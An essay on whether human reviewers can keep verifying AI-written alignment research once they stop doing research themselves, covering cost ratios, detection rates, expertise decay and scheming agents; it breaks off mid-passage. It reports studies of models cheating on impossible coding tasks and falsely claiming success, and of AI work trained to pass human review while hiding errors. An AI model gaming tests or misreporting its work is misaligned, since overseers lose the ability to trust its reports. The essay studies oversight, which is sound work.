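# Does checking alignment research stay easier than producing it once reviewers stop doing research?

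## The claim and what it assumes about the reviewer

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to find out whether they do. The leading AI companies plan to hand most of this work to AI systems and have people check the results. The plan depends on the claim that people can check research more easily than they can produce it. Today's reviewers are working researchers, or were until recently, but the plan would have them review research instead of doing it. The question is whether checking stays easier than producing for reviewers who no longer do research.

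*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides alignment work into three kinds. Empirical research means designing and running experiments, for example to see which training methods raise a score on an alignment benchmark. Conceptual research is theoretical or judgement-driven work on what the goal is and how to measure progress towards it. Direct alignment work makes a particular system more aligned, for instance by preparing training data. Cotton-Barratt counts the design of benchmarks and metrics as conceptual research, although in current practice it is closely tied to running experiments and is often the hardest part.

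### The plan to automate alignment research

The usual argument for automating alignment research is speed. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safely could take a huge amount of difficult work, perhaps in very little time, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026), about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about six times as many did by 2025.

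Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) that they believed evaluating alignment research was substantially easier than producing it. They therefore expected human researchers to spend more and more of their effort reviewing AI systems' work and less on producing their own, and they wanted eventually to hand over almost all of the mental labour. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike told Filan that AI would have to do 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks for research output to grow by factors of ten to a thousand.

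In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute sketch such a programme, drawing on earlier proposals by Leike, Carlsmith and others. The programme begins with an AI agent, Agent 0, that is not scheming, meaning that it does not pursue a hidden objective. Copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on how to align its more capable successor, Agent 1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming given the evidence. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which joins the workforce that assesses Agent 2. The cycle repeats, and the agents do a larger share of the research each time.

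The human job changes along the way. Early on, people choose the targets and directions and make most of the hard judgements: whether a result holds outside the experiment, whether a model has raised its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure, and whether the evidence as a whole is enough. Later, the agents invent new metrics and lines of research, and increasingly write the safety assessments too, using concepts that may become unfamiliar to human readers. People then evaluate the agents' work, give high-level direction and allocate resources. Bowkis and colleagues compare this late role to that of a funding body evaluating the outputs of a research grant.

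A mistake that gets past the reviewers becomes part of the evidence a developer uses to decide whether to deploy the next agent, which then does research of its own. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose the error. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment cannot safely rely on this, because a misaligned system could be in use before anyone found the mistake.

Some tasks depend on human judgement more than others. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success. On fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, reasonable experts may disagree. For some crisp tasks, a test can replace the reviewer. For example, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used benchmarks to judge whether an automated researcher's fix had worked. Carlsmith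 is most hopeful about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, and would use it to help automate the rest. The reviewer's own skill matters most for that remaining research.

### Leike's claim in 2022 and in 2026

Leike, who worked at OpenAI in 2022 and now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued for the claim at length in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022). He set the modest goal of having an automated researcher that makes progress faster than people can, rather than solving alignment for every future system. People could then evaluate its work instead of doing the research themselves. He argued that this would speed up research substantially, even if the AI were somewhat worse than people at producing it. Human evaluations of the AI's work would also provide a signal for training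 AI systems on harder tasks.

In support, he listed cases where evaluation is easier than generation. Computers can quickly verify solutions to many puzzles that take a long time to solve. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match. Buyers can compare smartphones that they could never build, and managers assess employees in far less time than the employees spend working. His last case was academic peer review. He also gave exceptions, such as encrypted images, and warned that work an AI has designed to mislead may be much harder to judge. He thought the examples gestured "very heavily" towards the same being true of alignment research, but did not prove it.

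The evaluators in these cases have little in common. A football spectator may never have kicked a ball, and a smartphone buyer judges a phone by using it, but peer reviewers at a research conference mostly write the kind of papers they review. Alignment research is much closer to peer review than to football, since there is no scoreboard to show whether an experiment supports its conclusion. Leike framed the principle as a fact about tasks, which leaves out who evaluates the work and whether that person still does such work.

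In the interview with Filan, he said his team had run preliminary experiments in which people who could not code used AI assistance to look for problems in code. They did not know how to ask the right questions, and he concluded that evaluators need some overlap with the domain. He also wanted more people to attempt theoretical work on alignment, and said that doing so would at least make them good at evaluating an automated researcher that attempted the same thing.

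In January 2026, Leike (2026) made expertise an explicit part of the argument. In *Alignment is not solved*, he expected people to be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher does, because alignment research is "our domain of expertise". He also reported that his team wrote most of its research code by hand at the beginning of 2025, and that a year later Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote almost all of it. Claude could carry out standard procedures, such as running evaluations or fine-tuning a model, mostly on its own. It also did most of the work of reading transcripts, the records of what models have said and done, which is itself a form of checking. In an informal poll, alignment managers were willing to give up 10 to 25 percent of their headcount to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. Scientific American (2026) reported Anthropic's figure that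 Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's systems, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in early 2025.

People are supposed to follow the automated researcher using expertise they gained largely by doing work that, by Leike's own account, Claude now does. This was not a contradiction as of January 2026, because someone who had written research code by hand a year earlier could presumably still read it. But the plan needs competent reviewers for as long as people are responsible for the outcome, and Leike did not estimate how long their expertise would last without the work.

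People still do some of the work, and frmsaul (2026), in the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, expects human researchers to go on deciding which metrics are worth maximising, working out how a system might cause harm, and interpreting surprising results. If good judgement comes more from that kind of work than from coding, it may not fade. However, Leike said that decisions requiring research taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's research time. Leike (2026) also wrote on X in April that most alignment research is not very crisp and takes research taste to evaluate. The handover may also happen so fast that skills have little time to fade, but reviewers would then have little time to catch mistakes.

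### Two meanings of "easier"

Leike told Filan that evaluation could be much easier than generation without being easy. The word "easier" tends to obscure this difference between how hard evaluation is relative to generation and how hard it is in absolute terms.

The hours needed to produce a result, divided by the hours spent checking it, limit how much people can gain by switching from production to review. Leike estimated in 2022 that a conference paper takes more than 1,000 hours to produce and about 12 hours to review, a ratio above 80. If every paper still needs 12 hours of human review, the same staff can review roughly 80 times as many papers as they used to write. A thousandfold increase in output, the top of the range Leike mentioned to Filan, would leave them about one hour per paper.

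The other quantity is the detection rate, the share of serious errors that a review catches. A high cost ratio is compatible with any detection rate. For example, a reviewer who approves every paper after reading the abstract has a very high cost ratio and catches almost nothing. The detection rate also means little without the share of sound papers the reviewer rejects, since rejecting everything would catch every error. If AI agents produce 1,000 papers and 100 of them contain a serious error, reviewers who catch 80 percent of the bad papers let 20 through. Reviewers who catch half let 50 through, and nobody learns of the difference unless the errors surface later.

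Loss of practice could lower either the detection rate or the cost ratio. A rusty reviewer may realise it, look more things up and rerun more of the analysis, which keeps the detection rate steady but lowers the cost ratio. Or the reviewer may read at the old speed and miss more errors. The cost ratio then stays the same, and a lab that recorded only reviewing hours would see no change.

Much of Leike's argument concerns speed, and it helps speed a great deal if checking research takes less work than producing it. In the interview, he gave the example of a person who reads a paper and recognises a good idea with good results. Finding a flaw that the paper's author missed is a different task, and someone who can do the first may not be able to do the second. A developer deciding whether the next agent is safe needs a detection rate high enough to rely on, however little work checking takes.

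### Active reviewers, lapsed reviewers and outsiders

An active reviewer still does research of the kind under review, while a lapsed reviewer used to but has stopped. Other reviewers have never done it, like the non-coders in Leike's preliminary experiments. Many of the staff who review AI-written research at the labs today are active in choosing questions but increasingly lapsed in writing code or reading raw transcripts. People who join after agents have taken over the experiments may never become active.

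A study that compares experts with novices can show that a reviewer must have learned the field at some point. Testing whether the reviewer must also keep doing research requires comparing reviewers who still do it with reviewers who have stopped. Even then, it may be hard to tell whether a reviewer who stopped has lost a skill or has kept it while the field moved on to other methods. Reviewing is also a kind of practice. Someone who reviews AI-written papers all day sees far more experiments than someone who runs their own, and might therefore get better at spotting bad ones.

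The comparison with a funding body is uncomfortable because Leike himself cited government funding agencies in 2022 as weak judges of research. He said that non-experts typically have to make the decisions and that a lot of low-quality work gets funded. A former alignment researcher in the late-stage role that Bowkis and colleagues describe would start with a clear advantage over such an official. The plan depends heavily on whether that advantage lasts for months or decades.

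No study so far appears to have given active and lapsed alignment researchers the same flawed work and counted the errors each group caught, so the evidence is indirect. Theories of expertise give reasons both for and against thinking that judgement outlasts practice. Experiments in other fields compare performers with observers and with people out of practice, and records of peer review and of professional judges indicate how well evaluators do in working institutions. Some trials have compared researchers' judgements of work on paper with what happened when people carried it out. The closest evidence comes from experiments with automated alignment researchers and from reports by software teams and AI labs whose staff now review more than they write, but this change is recent and its long-term effects on reviewers are still hard to see.

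## Arguments about when checking is easier than producing

Part of the intuition behind Leike's claim comes from computer science, where some answers are far harder to find than to check. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone else to recover them from the product. This is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

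### Problems with a short certificate

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, makes this idea precise with two classes of yes-or-no questions. P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A question is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checking procedure V such that the answer for an input x is yes exactly when V(x, y) accepts for some reasonably short piece of evidence y, called a certificate. For example, if the question is whether a number has a factor between 1 and 1,000, the certificate is the factor itself, and V checks it by division.

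Every question in P is also in NP, because V can ignore the certificate and compute the answer directly. In this sense, checking is never harder than solving. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. If they are different, then for some questions a "yes" can be checked quickly even though no quick method can find the answer. Even a proof that they differ would not establish how much harder solving is than checking for a particular problem such as factoring.

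The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that this supports a much weaker conclusion than people draw from it. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so someone who forms an intuition by thinking about NP has left out the problems where checking is hard. On Wentworth's account, the intuition shows only that verification is easier than generation among problems for which verification is easy.

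The certificate also can prove only one of the two answers. A hacker can prove that a program has a security hole by breaking into it. Proving that it has none requires ruling out every possible attack, and there may be no short proof of that. A commenter on Wentworth's post gave the similar example of checking that a plan contains no hidden message.

Research review is lopsided in the same way. A serious error often has a good certificate, meaning evidence that others can check quickly. A reviewer who finds the line of code where test data leaked into the training set can convince colleagues in minutes. A sound paper usually has no equivalent, so the reviewer checks the places where errors tend to be and eventually stops. Finding an unknown flaw is therefore a search problem, closer to factoring a number than to checking the factors. How often reviewers catch flaws depends on that search,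 so P versus NP offers little reassurance about the detection rate.

### The halting example and the option to reject

Wentworth gives writing a program that halts, meaning that it finishes instead of running forever, as an example of a task where producing is easier than checking. Any programmer can write such a program in one line, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly check, for every possible program, whether it halts.

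Several commenters thought the comparison was uneven because it compares writing one program with judging all programs. The one-line program is also trivial to check. One commenter suggested semiprimes, numbers that are the product of exactly two primes, as a better example. Making one takes a single multiplication, but deciding whether a large number is a semiprime seems to require factoring it. Even here, the difficulty of checking can depend on what the producer supplies. Someone who makes a semiprime can hand over its two primes, which makes the check quick.

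The strongest reply in the thread was that people who delegate work can reject whatever they cannot check, so they seldom have to decide borderline cases. The commenter who made it imagined asking for a program that halts and receiving one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic. That program halts only if the axioms are inconsistent, which nobody can settle by reading the code, so the commenter would ask for another program. Similarly, someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one barely over that height can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler.

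This answer works well when there is plenty of alternative work and the reviewer knows which work is too hard to follow. It helps less with work that looks easy to follow but is wrong. Another commenter in the thread suggested that an adversary might look for cases that fool the checker. The first commenter accepted that someone could hide a trick in an apparently obvious program, but expected that somebody else could point it out, after which the program would no longer look obvious. The commenter had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found the tricks relatively easy for laypeople to recognise once someone had pointed them out. This is evidence about how easily people can confirm a flaw, but it doesn't show how many of the tricks a reader would have found alone. The commenter also suggested measuring whether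 a problem takes one hour, ten or a hundred to notice, and how much expertise it takes, which would be much closer to what a developer needs to know about its reviewers.

The two sides in the thread also disagreed about how good checking has to be. One side argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers do not have to catch everything. If a missed error carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. The other side replied that nobody would then be competent to write papers either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. That seems right for deterring fraud, where a moderate chance of exposure may be enough, but it is much less reassuring when a single accepted error could lead a developer to deploy an unsafe agent.

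The rule of rejecting whatever one cannot check also relies on reviewers knowing what they can still judge. In the definition of NP, the verifier V is a fixed procedure that gives the same verdict whoever runs it. Proof assistants such as Lean, which check every step of a formally written proof, come close to this. For most research, V is a person, and the verdict depends on that person's skill. An active researcher may see from a training curve that a run went wrong halfway through, where someone else sees normal variation. Reviewers who have stopped doing research will reject more sound work if they know the limits of their skill, and accept more bad work if they don't.

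### Buyers who lack expertise

In a later essay, *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main bottleneck when people outsource mental work that they could not do themselves. If AI systems do the alignment research, the clients are their human overseers. The essay opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The client does not understand that the request is incoherent, and the expert cannot get this across.

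Wentworth gave an example of how this could go wrong. An overseer asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of an action it has proposed. Someone examines the model's internal workings and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. The overseer concludes that the model is not trying to deceive anyone and trusts the answer, but nobody has noticed that the answer is unrelated to whether the action is a good idea. Wentworth thought that at least 30 percent of the people who want to outsource alignment would notice this particular mistake, and he expected real ones to be subtler. Trial and error does not help clients who don't know that anything has gone wrong, because they don't know there is anything to fix.

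He thinks better software could help a little by making misunderstandings less likely, but its designer would again need expertise to know which misunderstandings to guard against. He therefore mainly advises people who hope to hand alignment research to AI to become better at it themselves, and to work on the difficult parts so that they know what to ask when an AI attempts them. He expects that a client who understands somewhat more will usually get somewhat better results.

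If expertise helps by degrees, losing some of it presumably hurts by degrees. A reviewer who stops doing research would not become like the client in the sketch overnight, and perhaps never would. But Wentworth is writing about people who have not yet learned enough, so his argument does not settle whether people who have learned enough can stop doing the work and keep what they know.

The obvious objection to Wentworth's argument is that people outsource mental work successfully all the time, and most office jobs consist of such work. No one person could design every part of a modern airliner, yet airlines buy airliners and passengers arrive safely. The argument would be far too strong if it implied that such arrangements generally fail.

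Several things make these arrangements work, and some of them are missing in alignment. Often the buyer can judge the result by using it, as with Leike's smartphones. Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that a team of engineers needs years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. An ordinary user could not tell whether it is secure, though. In other cases the buyer could have done the work but lacks the time, or the product is so standardised that a bad one stands out. Patients are poor judges of treatments, but they benefit because other doctors can recognise at least some bad ones. Outsiders would depend on alignment researchers in much the same way, but if the whole field stopped doing research, those experts would also be reviewers who no longer do research.

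A review published with Wentworth's essay makes a better case for outsourcing. The reviewer thinks Wentworth does not engage with the main source of hope for supporters of outsourcing, which is that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If that were mostly false, open debate would not work at all, and a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else. This is a strong reason to think that people can evaluate ideas they could not have had. It is weaker evidence about people who have left research, since scientific debate is largely among people who produce ideas. The reviewer also thinks outsourcing is plausible only for an organisation that moves one step at a time and spends a long time thinking about each proposal.

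In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traced much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to how easy verification is. He guessed that most of his purchases, such as his chair and keyboard, had flaws that he had not noticed and would have paid to remove. Commenters objected that the claim at issue was that verification is easier than generation, not that it is easy. A person who overlooks a flaw in a chair still does better by buying chairs than by building them. One commenter also rejected the essay's entire description of Christiano's views. Wentworth answered that, for AI risk, outsourcing fails if even one property necessary for survival is hard to verify.

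A reviewer can achieve only so much by rejecting papers. If nobody can produce easily checked evidence that the next agent is not scheming, the reviewer can keep rejecting what is submitted, but the developer must then either stop or accept weaker evidence. A reviewer who has lost some skill will find more of the available evidence hard to check.

### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

How much these arguments matter depends on the kind of research. Cotton-Barratt divides alignment work by what researchers do, and Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it.

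He uses "number go up" for work with a clear quantitative measure of success. His standard example is a language model's error in predicting internet text. Some alignment research fits this description, such as work to reduce how often a model flatters its users or cheats on tests. Once everyone has agreed on the measure, a reviewer has little to do except confirm the number. Confirming it doesn't show whether the measure was a good choice or whether a better score means a safer model.

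Carlsmith compares most empirical alignment research to normal science. Evaluators ask whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret the results, whether the interpretation fits other data and what it predicts. These questions are fuzzier, but he thinks people have a good record of answering them in physics and biology. He attributes this to experiments, which can expose a mistaken interpretation, and to formal methods such as mathematics. He finds work harder to evaluate when these are scarce, as in economics, where researchers often cannot run controlled experiments.

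In conceptual research, people can only think and argue. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy, forecasts of the distant future and, within alignment, describing how a system might become dangerous or making the overall case that it is safe. He considers the human record in such research fairly weak because disagreements last so long. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (Clymer, 2025) summarises critics who fear that the advantage of grading over generating "might be small" for this work. Clymer recalls how confused people were in 2021 about whether Christiano or the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was right about how suddenly AI would take off, even though many well-informed people had read both sides. An AI could likewise make reasonable points that its readers could not settle.

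Losing practice might do more damage in normal science than in conceptual research, even though conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate. In normal science, experienced researchers are good at recognising a faulty experiment, and the plan would have AI agents run the experiments. In conceptual research, reviewers may have less skill to lose if active experts cannot agree on an answer. But a second experiment can correct a reviewer's mistake in normal science, provided someone thinks to ask for it.

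Carlsmith also separates judging a piece of research from judging the process behind it. A scientist who reads a colleague's paper normally has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer. A reviewer may have much less reason to think this of an AI system, which might have learned to produce whatever gets a good rating, and so has to rely more on the paper itself. Handing research to AI could therefore require more technical judgement from reviewers while giving them less practice in using it.

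One of his arguments for optimism assumes that human researchers could eventually solve alignment without AI. To do so, they would have to be able to recognise a solution, since researchers evaluate their own work as they produce it. They should therefore also be able to recognise comparable work by an AI, at least if it is not trying to deceive them. The argument is reasonable, but it is about active researchers, who check ideas while trying them out and know what they tried before. It does not guarantee that they could recognise the same solution after some years of only reading research.

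Carlsmith allows that evaluation could improve over time. AI systems could help people split an evaluation into smaller parts, and automated researchers could run experiments to find out which kinds of help work. He is not sure how far this would go. He doubts that a huge team of average crowdworkers could evaluate new work in string theory, even if they could listen to AIs debating it. He describes the tools getting better and the research getting harder, but takes the expertise of the human researchers who use the tools as given.

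### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic about human judgement. They point out that a fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise, such as recognising a bus in a picture, which people do reliably even if they cannot define a bus. They worry about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A second opinion helps much less with a mistake that every reviewer is inclined to make than with random mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that an ether carried light waves.

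Two such tasks are especially important for a safety assessment. The first is judging how much honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and other substitutes reveal about a powerful AI, since researchers cannot put the AI itself in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. The second is combining many results whose errors may be related. If ten papers each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, all ten will be wrong about once in ten billion cases. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, they will all be wrong in one case out of ten. An assessment that overlooks the shared assumption could be far too confident, even if each paper passes a careful review.

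Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to catch. The most important is optimisation pressure. Developers train AI systems on human approval, which rewards work that looks right to the people judging it. Training removes the errors that the judges notice and leaves the ones they miss. This can happen even if the AI does not intend to deceive anyone.

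AI agents may also make mistakes that a human researcher would not. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", a file name that the model being tested can see. A reviewer might not think to check for this, because no competent colleague would do it. Agents built from the same model are likely to share their mistakes, so their results are less independent than they appear. Agents also produce so much research that reviewers may have to hurry. Some correct solutions might rest on arguments that no human can follow, so nobody could find an error in them.

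Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks as evidence that models produce misleading work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. Newer models have since replaced both. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledged in May 2026 that many such errors were relatively easy to catch, so their argument depends on whether that changes as the tasks get harder.

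Doing research would help reviewers with some of these problems more than others. Someone who runs experiments every week may quickly notice a badly chosen baseline, but could be as surprised as anyone by the file name. For mistakes peculiar to AI, reading a lot of AI-written research might prepare reviewers better than doing their own. Doing research would not help them understand an incomprehensible argument.

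However, optimisation pressure could make a loss of skill more harmful. If reviewers gradually stopped noticing some kind of error, and developers kept using the reviewers' approval as a training signal, training would no longer discourage that error, and it might become more common in the papers they review. This goes beyond what Bowkis and colleagues argue, but it follows from the mechanism they describe. The problem would also be hard to detect from inside a lab, because the approval rate could stay the same or even rise.

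They argue that supervision gets harder over time because agents produce more complex work and capable models have more ways to misbehave. They suggest that developers could select and train their judges, build better interfaces for review or organise structured discussions among experts, but they expect these measures to be insufficient because human judgement has basic limits. They allow for better reviewers, but their reasons for expecting trouble all concern the work under review, not a decline in the reviewers' own skill. One of their proposed experiments would give non-experts tasks that domain experts can judge reliably, and measure how much various oversight methods help. It could easily be adapted to show how far lapsed reviewers fall short of active ones by replacing the non-experts with former researchers.

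### A worked example

When a reviewer loses research skill, the ratio of production time to checking time can rise while the share of errors caught falls, as an invented example shows. Suppose an active researcher would need 1,000 hours to produce a result and takes 12 hours to check one, catching 80 percent of serious errors. After several years without doing research, the same person would need 3,000 hours to produce the result, because the tools have changed and the person is out of practice. Checking would now take 24 hours and catch 50 percent of serious errors.

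| | Active reviewer | Lapsed reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to produce a result | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Hours to check a result | 12 | 24 |
| Cost ratio | 83 | 125 |
| Serious errors caught | 80% | 50% |
| Flawed papers accepted, out of 30 | 6 | 15 |
| Sound papers accepted, out of 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Flawed share of accepted papers | 8% | 18% |

The ratio of producing time to checking time rises from 83 to 125, so checking has become easier relative to producing, but only because the reviewer's ability to produce has declined faster than their ability to check. Nobody benefits, since an AI agent writes the papers either way and the reviewer spends twice as long on each one. For someone who could never produce the result, the ratio is infinite.

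Meanwhile, the quality of review has fallen. Suppose 30 out of 100 papers contain a serious error and both reviewers accept all the sound ones. The active reviewer accepts 76 papers, 6 of them flawed, while the lapsed reviewer accepts 85, 15 of them flawed. In general, if a fraction f of the papers is flawed and the reviewer catches a fraction d of those, the flawed share of accepted papers is f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)].

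A lab could make up some of the difference with a second lapsed reviewer. If the two missed errors independently, together they would catch 75 percent, and the flawed share would drop to about 10 percent, though this would take 48 hours per paper. But people who stopped doing the same kind of research at the same time might well miss the same errors.

Better papers would help too. If only 10 in 100 were flawed, the lapsed reviewer, who detects 50 percent of flawed papers, would let 5 through. About 5 percent of the accepted papers would then be flawed, a smaller share than when the active reviewer checked the original batch. So if AI agents improve quickly enough, reviewers could lose skill without accepting more bad research. The developer would still need a way to tell that the agents had improved, and the lapsed reviewer, having found 5 flawed papers in the better batch, might assume there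 were no others.

The numbers could easily be different. If producing took the lapsed reviewer only 1,500 hours, the ratio of producing time to checking time would fall to about 63, and the same number of flawed papers would get through. In both versions checking takes far less time than producing, so Leike's claim remains true of relative time, even though the reviewer now misses half of the serious errors.

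## Theories of whether judgment depends on practice

The worked example assumes that the lapsed reviewer misses half of the serious errors. Whether a real lapsed reviewer would miss that many depends on what reviewers use to judge a paper. If they relied on a set of rules, a former researcher could write the rules down and consult them for decades.

### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, thought that no written rules could capture everything a skilled person knows. He called the remainder tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he argued that such skills pass from master to apprentice by example, so a craft dies out if a whole generation stops practising it. If research judgement is like this, a lab could not preserve it in a manual.

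*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes neonatal intensive care nurses who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they did it. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified a range of cues, some of which were new to the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at other hospitals now learn these cues in a training programme. Tacit knowledge can therefore sometimes be put into words, but the researchers had to get it from practising nurses.

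Scientists also use tacit knowledge to judge papers. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes a survey in which Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, sent a paper to a small group of physicists who study gravitational waves. The paper, by a physics professor, attacked the standard method of detecting the waves. One respondent called it professionally done, but they all recognised it as fringe work and chose not to study it. Their reasons included its style, its unfamiliar author and journal, and citations that kept returning to the same few people.

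Many of these cues would be useless for AI-written research, because the same model might write both the sound papers and the flawed ones. Active reviewers would lose these cues too, which could narrow their advantage over lapsed reviewers. Cues in the experiments, such as an odd-looking training curve, would still help anyone able to read them.

### Bainbridge on people who monitor machines

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument that monitoring requires skills people maintain only by doing the work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

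Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner tends to overshoot and make it oscillate around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. Yet the operator usually takes over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal.

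According to Bainbridge, knowledge fades too. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing whether that worked. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for this. Operators also need a picture of what the process is doing now, and some used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to build one. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had gained by running the process by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

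Monitoring would be difficult even for an operator whose skills never faded. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm helps, but someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has little basis for overruling it.

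Some of this applies only weakly to reading research. Reviewers rarely need fast hands, and they can put a doubtful paper aside for a week. Bainbridge ended by noting that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, but reviewers would be under time pressure if a thousandfold increase in output left them an hour per paper. Reading is also more engaging than watching a dial, although someone who has found nothing wrong in a hundred papers may read the next one less carefully. Bainbridge observed that operators keeping a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and a reviewer could fill in a checklist in the same way.

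Bainbridge's points about knowledge apply better to reviewing research. Researchers who run their own experiments see how those experiments fail and remember what the team has already tried, and a finished paper conveys little of either. Today's reviewers learned by doing research, but their successors may not. Like Bainbridge's operators, reviewers will have trouble overruling the computer once the agents are better researchers than they are. Bainbridge also wondered how much operators would learn from displays so clear that they never had to think about them. It is reasonable to have the same worry about AI-written summaries of AI-written papers.

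However, she offered little evidence that people who monitor lose their knowledge. To show that memory depends on use, she asked readers to consider a school subject they had passed an exam in and not thought about since, but a full-time reviewer thinks about experiments every day. Experiments on pilots, covered in the next section, measure the loss more directly.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. The equivalent for reviewers would be to keep running some experiments of their own. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She thought the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice.

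### Expertise learned through conversation

Collins and Robert Evans developed the main opposing theory. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about that work as its practitioners do. A community can develop this way of talking only if some of its members do the work. But they argue that an individual can learn it, along with much of the tacit knowledge it carries, by talking with those members for long enough. In the strongest version of the theory, which they call a bold conjecture, someone who learned only by talking could match a practitioner on any test that used language alone.

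Collins is their best-known example. He first interviewed gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, and from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with any other group, including sociologists. He could not do their calculations or help build their detectors. In 2000, he argued with Barry Barish, the director of the American observatory LIGO, about whether physicists had learned enough about noise from a 40-metre prototype to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that the noise was already low enough and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked, as a good reviewer would, whether the prototype had used power recycling, a configuration that the large detectors would need, and whether this could introduce new noise. Barish agreed that it could, but considered such noise a technical problem rather than a fundamental one.

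Collins and Evans think peer review and grant assessment would be impossible without interactional expertise, because reviewers often judge work they don't do themselves. In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins (2020) describes a field as a group of specialists who each practise one speciality, or perhaps two, and understand the others through a shared language. Compared with any one specialist, an outsider fluent in that language may lack only a single practical skill. Collins concludes that fluent people can make practical judgements as good as practitioners', and cites managers of large scientific projects as evidence.

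Collins's argument explains well how a reviewer can judge a neighbouring speciality. But most such reviewers still do research of some kind, and their own failed experiments may help them recognise someone else's, which his argument does not rule out. Collins also did not think his understanding entitled him to decide how to build the detectors, because Barish had to take responsibility for that decision and nothing depended on what Collins thought. Alignment reviewers who had stopped doing research would still be responsible for their decisions.

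### The imitation tests

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports two tests of whether Collins could pass as a gravitational-wave physicist. In the first, which *Nature* covered in 2006, a physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and a second physicist answered them by email. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers and tried to identify Collins. Seven could not tell, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

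The test was easier than it may sound. As Collins and Evans acknowledge, the rules banned mathematical questions, and the organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. Collins faced only one physicist, and the judges' failure to tell them apart does not show that they knew the same amount. No one asked him to find an error in a paper. It is still impressive that a sociologist could explain the physics well enough to fool specialists.

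By 2015, Collins was attending only about one meeting a year and suspected that his expertise had faded. B. S. Sathyaprakash, a physics professor at Cardiff, wrote eight new questions. Collins answered them, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Several groups then marked the answers in random order, giving each one to four points, for a maximum total of 32.

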